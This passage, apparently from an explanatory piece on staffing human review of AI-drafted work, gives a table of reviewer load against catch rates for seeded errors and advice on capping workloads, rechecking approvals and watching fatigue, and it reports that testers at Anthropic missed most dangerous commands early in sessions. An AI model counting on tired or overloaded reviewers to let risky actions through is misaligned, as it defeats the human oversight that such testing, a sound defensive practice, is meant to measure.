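|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15.3 | 200 | 90% |
| 25 | 12.2 | 200 | 89% |
| 30 | 10.2 | 200 | 80% |
| 40 | 7.7 | 200 | 62% |

If the office requires a catch rate of at least 85%, it should limit each reviewer to 25 drafts a day, which would let its 59 reviewers handle 1,475 in total. With 200 seeded errors at each step, the office has about an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 90% to 80%. At 24 seeded errors a day, each step takes nearly two weeks, which also allows some time for tiredness to affect catch rates. Cytology supervisors already set each screener's limit based on accuracy, within the legal maximum.

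Raising the load in live work will probably cause reviewers to miss more real errors during the test, so the office should have someone else recheck the drafts approved at the heavier loads before they take effect. It should also compare catch rates early and late in the day, because an average can hide a fall like the one Anthropic saw within a session. Becker and colleagues suggest using seeded errors to see when a person's performance dips and she needs a break. The office would have to repeat the test whenever the program changes, since a new version may make different mistakes.

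Sometimes the catch rate is low even at the lightest load. Anthropic's testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands early in their sessions, so limiting the number of prompts wouldn't have made them reliable. The employer then has to give reviewers better information, choose people who know the work or find another kind of check.
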